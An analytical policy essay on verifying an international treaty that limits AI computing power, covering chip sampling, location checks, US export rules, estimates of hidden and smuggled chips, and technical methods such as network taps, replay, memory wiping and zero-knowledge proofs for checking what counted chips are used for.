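If 1 per cent of the chips are missing and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. That chance is almost the same for a stock of ten million chips as for one million, but 1 per cent of ten million is 100,000 chips, compared with 10,000 for the smaller stock. To find smaller losses, inspectors have to check more chips. The next table assumes a declared stock of one million H100s, and its last column again assumes that the missing chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

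| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 0.01% | 100 | 30,000 | 9½ months |

If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, 300 checks a year would be far too few. They might be enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because ten thousand missing chips would take years to reach it.

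The formula assumes that every declared chip has the same chance of selection. Inspectors would be tempted to save on travel by checking many chips at a few sites, but this can be much less likely to detect missing chips. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 200 sites, and the missing 10,000 are the entire declared contents of two of them. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have about a 10 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those two, however many chips they examine at each site. Checking 300 chips drawn from the whole register might mean visiting most of the 200 sites.

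A single missing chip would not prove a violation. If careless records made 0.5 per cent of an honest state's chips impossible to find, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 78 per cent of the time. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many missing chips should lead to a wider search and how long the owner has to produce one. Because inspectors draw the sample from the register, it can show whether the declared entries are correct but cannot reveal chips the state left out.

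Avellar describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Baker is more optimistic about inspections under a treaty. Baker roughly estimates that their direct cost would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, provided the rules cover only compute-intensive AI development in data centres.

### Cameras and remote location checks

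Cameras can monitor the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors install them mainly to check that declared chips do not leave the building. The cameras would need a view of every exit, seals that show whether anyone has opened them, and recordings that the host can't alter. If a power cut left a gap in the footage, inspectors couldn't tell whether chips had been removed during it, so they would have to return and count again.

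Avellar also considers video tours, in which an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera. They cost less than a visit, but the host can stage them or fake the footage with AI. CSET's researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based checks met every criterion, while video inspections, inventory software and GPS all fell short on security. Avellar is willing to use an imperfect method if it makes smuggling more expensive, which is reasonable against smugglers. But a treaty's checks would have to withstand cheating by a government, so CSET's stricter standard is the better one here.

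In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, roughly the distance from Beijing to Shanghai. Congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, and measurements from several servers narrow the area. IAPS points out that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

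Ping-based checks are cheap. CSET's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. IAPS thinks manufacturers could soon provide the checks through software alone. But these judgements concern exports, where the question is whether a chip meant for Malaysia has ended up in China. Under a treaty with China, most of the relevant chips would be in China legitimately, and inspectors would want to know whether a chip was in its declared data centre or in an undeclared building across the city, which signal timing is too imprecise to show.

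The checks also work only on chips that respond. Avellar notes that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. An honest owner may have switched a chip off for repairs, so a missing response is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove diversion. Avellar suggests using remote checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Under a treaty, chips that don't respond would be obvious ones to inspect.

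### Partial counts in US law

The January 2026 rule allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to consider licences for selling some fairly advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial as it did before. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both the H200 and the MI325X fall within these limits. An applicant must declare how many units of the product it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. Its total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of the total for those American customers. For example, a company that had shipped 400,000 H200s to them could export at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

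The exporter must also hire an independent American laboratory to test every shipment, though the laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch. The applicant has to describe the security at the receiving site and list certain remote users, including those in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to check relevant parts of these statements routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

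This is a declaration with some verification, but it covers one product at a time and only what the exporter has shipped. The rule does not require anyone to go to China a year later and count the chips. The rule may now produce few new figures, because Nvidia has told investors it has stopped selling H200s under these licences, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

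The November rule counts computing capacity that customers use remotely. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks, so even customers below the threshold could break the strictest proposed training limit.

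The rule can also apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation once it starts using such chips to supply restricted customers above the threshold. Exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers. For the five countries that now need licences, companies based in the United States are exempt if reports are filed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the recipients must file them every month, whereas Morrison Foerster says that the duty falls on the exporter or whoever transfers the chips. Malaysia plans its own count, and its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

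According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, the American government earlier extended its "validated end-user" programme to data centres, so that operators with strict physical and computer security could be approved in advance and receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme could have given inspectors an initial list of cooperative sites, but the November rule abolished the data-centre part of it, according to Katten and to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

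Congress is close to requiring location checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, would allow several methods, including periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, ping-based checks, and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips abroad. The Commerce Secretary could also accept other methods.

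The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives owners time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound because the sampling calculation fails if the owner knows which chips the inspectors will ask for.

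The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits. This requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though the software has not yet been shown to withstand an owner who tries to deceive it.

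Eastland reported that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The Act would apply to chips that leave the United States. American data centres would still have no duty to let anyone count their chips, which a Chinese inspector would ask to see first.

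## How much compute could remain outside the count?

Checks on declared chips cannot reveal the ones a state left out, so a rival also needs its own estimate of how many chips the state has and where they might be. Intelligence agencies may have good estimates, but the most detailed public one is probably *AI Chip Owners*, a ledger kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch also keeps a ledger of the data centres that house the chips. It built neither ledger for arms control, but the gaps in them suggest roughly where inspectors would have to start.

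### Who owns the chips

To build the ownership ledger, the researchers start with the data-centre revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter. They divide the revenue from each chip model by an estimated price to get the number sold. If a model earned $9 billion in a quarter at $30,000 per chip, for example, Nvidia sold about 300,000 of them. The researchers then allocate the chips among buyers using company statements, press reports and financial analysts' work.

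Epoch AI checks some of these shares against what the buyers spend. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 per cent in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital budget. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13 per cent. The ledger therefore consists of informed estimates, which nobody has compared with the chips themselves.

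Koopmanschap and Barten use the ledger to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. The units they call chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million of those by the end of 2025. The ledger attributes the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese companies as a group (1.12 million) and "other" owners (3.36 million).

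Most of those other owners are probably not hiding anything. According to Epoch AI, the most important are likely to be smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity and rents it out openly. The category also includes national laboratories, companies that buy chips for their own use, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. "Owner unknown" means only that the researchers lack the figures to separate these buyers. Under a treaty, governments could order the buyers to declare their chips.

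Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips with no known owner. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound holds only if the traced chips are where their owners say they are. A sales record shows who bought the chips, but a government could still move them somewhere else.

Records can also be wrong by millions of H100-equivalents without any deception. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in server factories or waiting for installation. In April 2026 Epoch AI also corrected a bookkeeping error that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the "other" category, about as many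 as Koopmanschap and Barten think might have no known owner.

### Where the chips are

Finding the buildings is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that open-source researchers had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, but that figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered just 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated coverage at 44 per cent, across 86 sites. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites, including Colossus 2 in Memphis, which alone has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Much of the increase came from looking at more sites, so most of the missing 85 per cent had not been kept secret but had yet to be examined.

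The researchers find candidates through company announcements, news, databases and social media, then study satellite images, building permits and company documents. According to TechSpot, they estimate a site's power use by counting the cooling units outside the building and measuring the fans, and these estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. A site that appears to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents might hold 50,000 or 200,000. This is accurate enough to find a large data centre but not to check its owner's declaration.

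A search that starts with announcements will also do worse against a state that makes none. The 44 per cent is a share of all chips, most of which belong to companies with no wish to hide them, so we cannot infer that the same methods would find 44 per cent of a secret stock.

### What outsiders can detect at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider how well a search would find facilities of four sizes. The table summarises their findings, assuming about one kilowatt per H100 for the chip, its server and its cooling.

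| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Hard to hide, but searchers could not exclude it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Searchers could not exclude it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to tell from other buildings | Detection from outside unlikely |
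| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign | Detection from outside unlikely |

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small need such equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

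Operators of 1-megawatt sites normally use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and need only packaged air conditioning, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside, and they need permission to fly over the country.

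Joshua Clymer tested the idea in 2025 with an image classifier, a program that learns to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). They do not give the number of larger sites, which affects how strongly the result suggests that the classifier is reliable. A classifier that finds only 86 per cent of large data centres would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding 20 out of 20.

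Satellite detection could start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, because the largest of the four missed sites was 3.2 megawatts and the test included nothing between those sizes. False alarms are a further problem. If a classifier examined 100,000 ordinary buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have to rule out a thousand sites.

Power records provide a partly independent check. A data centre uses a lot of electricity day and night, whereas an office uses much less after people go home. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A utility would notice a load of 10 megawatts without knowing that it came from AI chips, and a load of 100 kilowatts would look like that of millions of other customers.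 Foreign inspectors would also need the utility to show them its records.

Sales records, permits, company filings or a report from an employee may lead to a site and reveal what it is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten rate these as the only methods with some chance of finding a facility of 100 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is concealing it. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so the chance of finding them this way is also lower.

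Intelligence agencies have other methods, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that these lower the limits much. The most distinctive network traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data centre, so little of it can be seen by monitoring the internet connection. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be near the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The sizes in the table are limits for open research. Agencies may do better by combining methods, so the true limits could be lower.

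### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because a hidden site could be small. A state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, they write, if it already had the chips. Such a cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Clymer's classifier was not tested on sites in that range. Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 chips, and could match a single large data centre if developers learn to train one model efficiently across many sites. Scher and Thiergart suppose that this might cost 30 per cent more, which a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford.

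They also expect the search to become harder. Computing performance per watt has been improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do about ten times as much computing after five years. A search for buildings would also intrude on many irrelevant sites, because more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Some of those sites run classified government networks.

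This is a good argument for watching the factories, but it applies mainly to future chips. Factory inspectors cannot find a chip that left the plant before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors controlled all new production, they would only need to search for the chips that existed when each state joined. Watching factories and searching for existing stock cover different chips, and Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend using both.

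A search may also be more likely to find one of many small sites than the detection limit for a single site suggests. Suppose a state had 20 hidden clusters and a rival had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding any particular one. If the chances were independent, the rival would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year. If the chance for each cluster were only 2 per cent, the rival would still have a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a tested detection rate for sites that a government is trying to hide. The chances would also not be fully independent, since the same precautions could protect every site. Still, each additional site needs more staff and suppliers and adds another chance of a mistake, and one discovery would justify a much wider search.

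### Gaps in the sales records

The largest gap is the stock that owners already hold, which is growing quickly. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 per cent of the total for the five chip designers it compared. Together, the five shipped about 4.5 million in three months, more than a fifth of everything sold until then. If governments waited another year to start tracking production, inspectors would have many more chips to trace afterwards.

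Old chips matter less because sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the stock. This limits the gap left by Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which goes back only to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. If a treaty kept new chips from going uncounted, most of the chips missing from the count at the start would wear out within about six years.

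A sales ledger can miss a large amount of smuggled compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. Nvidia sold these chips to someone, so they are probably in the ledger's world total but under the wrong owner.

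The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that public indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

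Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. One involves servers made by Supermicro and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued servers containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Applying the chip balance to this one company therefore leaves about 50,000 processors unaccounted for. The gap does not show where they went, and the model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

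Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch assumes a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Its result is close to the 452,000 H100-equivalents estimated earlier by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, but the two estimates are not independent because both build on a model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

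The estimate of 660,000 chips is evidence of how inaccurate trade records can be when buyers have a strong reason to mislead sellers, but it shouldn't be used as the number of chips China would leave out of a declaration. Although the chips are missing from American records, selling them is legal in China, and the Chinese government could find many of the owners and declare their chips.

Chips that China makes for itself are harder to verify than imports. Inspectors can compare a Chinese buyer's record of an imported chip with the foreign seller's, but when a Chinese factory makes a chip for a Chinese customer, every record is in China. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, by Voronoi's figures, a rate of about 530,000 a year. Epoch AI's ledger assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to China, and Huawei is the only Chinese designer it covers. Koopmanschap and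 Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Unreported output from a known factory is a more realistic worry.

The ledger leaves out gaming processors, phones and personal computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. No government could use that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer devices.

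That reassurance is weaker under a strict treaty. If the training limit were a hundredth of the frontier level, and the need for hardware fell in proportion, 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of the world's devices would be enough. The AI Futures Project also sees a risk if production of consumer hardware doubles, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. It suggests either limiting production at that point or redesigning the chips so they cannot train AI. Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice any large-scale attempt to pool consumer processors.

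### Converting shares into chips

The AI Futures Project estimates how much of the world's compute would escape monitoring under Plan A, and the optimistic end of its 80 per cent interval is 0.1 per cent. Astral Codex Ten says the project expects to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan as assuming that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the modelling of covert projects as a current best guess and lists it for further work.

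The number of chips these shares represent depends on when the count takes place. *AI 2040* assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the total sold by the end of 2025.

| Share outside monitoring | Of 20.2 million (end of 2025) | Of 200 million (start of 2029 in *AI 2040*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 3 million |

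In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25 per cent of the world's stock in 2029, but it would have been 2.5 per cent at the end of 2025. A treaty that kept the unmonitored share constant would therefore let the hidden stock grow with the industry. A limit on the absolute number would be stricter, and more useful to a rival worried about a particular training run.

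Current public data are not precise enough to confirm that as little as 0.1 per cent of compute is outside the count. At the end of 2025, inspectors would have had to account for all but 20,000 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, while the 90 per cent interval for smuggling into China alone was 1.3 million wide. Declarations, serial numbers and access to factories would greatly narrow that uncertainty, but only for states that agreed to provide them.

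## Can inspectors tell what the counted chips are doing?

Inspectors who had visited every declared data centre and found every chip on the register would know how much computing the state could do, but not what it was using the chips for. A data centre with 100,000 H100s might spend all year answering customers' questions, which most of the proposals would allow. If its owner switched it to training, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours.

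Monitoring how chips are used can't remove this latent capability, because the chips are still there after the inspectors leave. But it could help the other parties notice a prohibited run while it is under way or soon afterwards.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of each training run that were detailed enough to prove how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would later pick some chips, retrieve their snapshots and ask the developer to account for the weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored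 stock.

Training changes a model's weights at every step, so snapshots can help show whether a chip is training. If a chip's snapshots stay identical for a month, the chip has probably been running a finished model. If they keep changing, either the chip is training or its owner keeps loading different models, and the records should show which. As with missing chips, inspectors would need to check only a random sample, because large runs occupy many chips for a long time.

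The scheme is meant to keep models, data and training settings confidential, and it doesn't affect consumer devices. But it works only if owners can't alter the firmware and inspectors can tell a genuine training record from a forged one. Shavit left the problem of authenticating training records to further research.

### Six layers of verification

Later designs rely less on the chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement, called layers. The working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and was published before formal peer review.

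| Layer | What it could show by itself | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code, models and data the chip ran | A rival may not trust the supplier, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Whether that data matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to all the computing done | Unsolved technical problems |
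| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and reports | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People may lie without being detected |
| National intelligence | Any violation that leaves traces agencies can collect | Hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. That seems optimistic for the three layers that depend on people, since their paper describes the effectiveness of each as unclear. Combining layers is more convincing, because if three independent layers each had an even chance of exposing a violation, it would escape all three only one time in eight.

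The layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical layers can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The strictest proposed treaty would need more sensitive monitoring, since a hundred H100s are enough to exceed its training limit within a year.

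### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Network taps have received the most detailed design work. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add them to existing data centres, so a treaty would not have to wait for new chips. But the traffic contains customers' messages and the owner's business secrets, which a rival's inspectors must not see.

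Designers get around this with hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing the data even slightly produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. An owner who hands over a hash therefore commits to the original data without revealing it.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this could work for a customer's request:

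1. The request enters a monitored group of chips and the answer leaves by the same link. A tap on the link hashes all the traffic in both directions, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the owner and the inspectors receive the same signal. The owner recalculates them to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The owner stores the original traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of the work it represents.
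4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner enters the matching data into a sealed auditing room inside the data centre.
5. Computers in the room, some supplied by each side, check that the data produces the original hashes. They then repeat the calculation with the declared model and compare the answers.
6. If the computers agree, they release a verdict in a format that both sides have approved, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

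If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If a replayed calculation gives a different answer, inspectors need to investigate, because the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. If faults caused one in 100,000 replays of true declarations to fail, inspectors who made 3,000 checks a day would see a false alarm about once a month. The parties would need to agree on a procedure for settling such cases.

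Rounding also complicates replay. A machine that kept three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it started from the left, but as 1,010 if it added the two fours first. AI chips add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. A replay might therefore differ slightly from the original even if nobody cheated.

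*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, shows that a replay can match exactly if the owner records these details. The method does not slow the original work, but the software must avoid certain operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion weights, using a program not yet optimised for speed. Frontier models are far larger, but inspectors would repeat only a tiny sample of the work. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough, however much work the data centre does.

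### How many checks are enough?

The formula for finding missing chips also applies to checking the requests that chips answer. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of all requests break the rules. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, so a sample of 3,000 would be about one request in six million.

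A violation of 0.1 per cent could still matter, because in this example it would equal the work of 200 chips. If they were H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in just under five months. But inspectors would keep taking samples during that time. Even 21 checks a day would total about 3,000 over the whole run, giving a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one piece of it. At 3,000 checks a day, inspectors would probably catch it on the first day.

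This calculation assumes that the prohibited work appears in the recorded traffic and that every check recognises it. A tap on the data centre's external link records only what enters and leaves. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such a tap does not directly prevent hidden work. They aim instead to make it infeasible to get the results out secretly. Taps on the internal networks could capture the work itself, but those networks carry far more data, and engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters can copy such fast signals.

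Cankaya thinks the system can deter cheating without being perfect, because a state trying to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once. That is reasonable for secret cheating, but it doesn't cover a state that expels the inspectors and starts training openly.

### Slower links and empty memories

Another approach is to make the chips unsuitable for large training runs. During training, racks of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights, while a rack that runs a finished model mainly receives questions and sends answers. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks. Inspectors could also limit how much data passes over the remaining links.

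Suppose a cap let each rack send at most 10 megabytes per second. An update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. But text takes up little space. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that chatbot services add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token they send, so the rack could still send nearly 50,000 tokens a second. Video needs much more capacity, so a cap designed for text could rule out some legitimate services.

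How much a cap would slow training is uncertain, because researchers are developing methods that exchange less data, and there seems to be no published test of how well they would work on a frontier cluster with links this slow. A cap also does not limit training within a single isolated group of chips. Three hundred H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP this way in a little over three months.

Regular memory wiping could interrupt such a run, because training has to carry its latest weights forward from one day to the next. The inspectors would choose a starting value and have the owner fill the chips' memory with numbers calculated from it. They would then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. If the memory is full of these numbers, it can't contain anything else. Afterwards, the owner would reload only approved models.

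*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports a hardware engineering firm's first tests. The firm built a working version of the memory wipe on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached disk. It also measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200s could calculate the numbers used to fill the memory. At first, filling 130 gigabytes would have taken about 60 hours, mainly because the method calculates some 2,000 numbers for each one it keeps. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made the calculation much faster.

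From these measurements, samdorey estimates that a GB200 compute tray, a newer Nvidia server, would take 43 minutes to wipe if inspectors ignored its disks. Wiping it once a day would take up about 3 per cent of its working time, plus the time for the inspectors' questions and for reloading the model. Wiping the disks too could take more than 24 hours. The firm's test disk averaged only 160 megabytes per second, a small fraction of its advertised speed, and needed an hour and 35 minutes to write one terabyte. A GB200 system may have 15 terabytes. Daily wiping would therefore be practical only if the disks were elsewhere or the firm found a much faster way to erase them.

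### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private information behind it. For example, the owner could prove that an answer came from a model whose hash the inspectors already had, while keeping the weights secret. This would avoid the need for an auditing room where a rival's computers process the owner's data.

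Producing such proofs is slow. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself should take the chip about half a second, so the proof took well over a thousand times as long. Proving everything a data centre does would be impractical at that rate, but inspectors would again need proofs for only a sample of the work.

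At the measured speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. Those 100 chips would be 0.05 per cent of Cankaya's fleet of 200,000. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much chip time, which would raise the share to 0.5 per cent, assuming the trend seen in small models continues.

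Current systems work with whole numbers and have to imitate an AI chip's rounding, so nobody has yet combined them with exact replay of a large model. Most also require the owner to publish the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its parts), which a company may regard as a trade secret.

### Which claims require secrets?

These tools can support different claims, and some claims require much less disclosure than others.

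Total FLOP is the easiest quantity to check, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their running time and their power use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design for secure processors that would monitor AI chips from inside tamper-evident enclosures, includes counting FLOP across several chips as a worked example. But inspectors can learn little about compliance from the total alone. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, whether they were used for a single training run or to answer millions of customers' questions. To enforce a limit on each run, inspectors also have to know how the owner divided the total between jobs.

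Inspectors could use link limits and memory wiping to check that chips run only inference, without seeing the model or the customers' messages. They could also look for patterns in power use and other measurements. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used a language model to classify a workload as training or inference from data on power, temperature, memory and chip activity.

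The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that their computing patterns could become harder to tell apart. It adds that models are gaining more capability from the computing they do while answering, so a rule that restricts only training might miss some dangerous uses. Training already includes some inference, because developers have models attempt tasks and then train them on the results.

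Checking that a declared model is the one running requires the most access. The owner first commits to a hash of the weights, and a replay then shows whether those weights produced a given answer. The weights and some customers' messages have to enter the auditing room for the replay. No inspector reads them, but computers supplied by the inspectors' government process them, and a state worried about espionage is most likely to object to this. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this exposure if they come to require little enough computation.

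A successful check of this kind shows only that the model is the declared one. If the treaty also required the model to pass safety tests, inspectors would have to confirm that the tests used the same weights.

### What exists so far

Most of the individual parts exist in some form, but the systems that would combine them are still mostly on paper.

| Tool | Built or measured | Still a design or a research problem |
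|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at Deutsche Börse | A tap that two rival states could both rely on |
| Replay | Exact replay of a four-billion-weight model | Efficient exact replay of frontier models |
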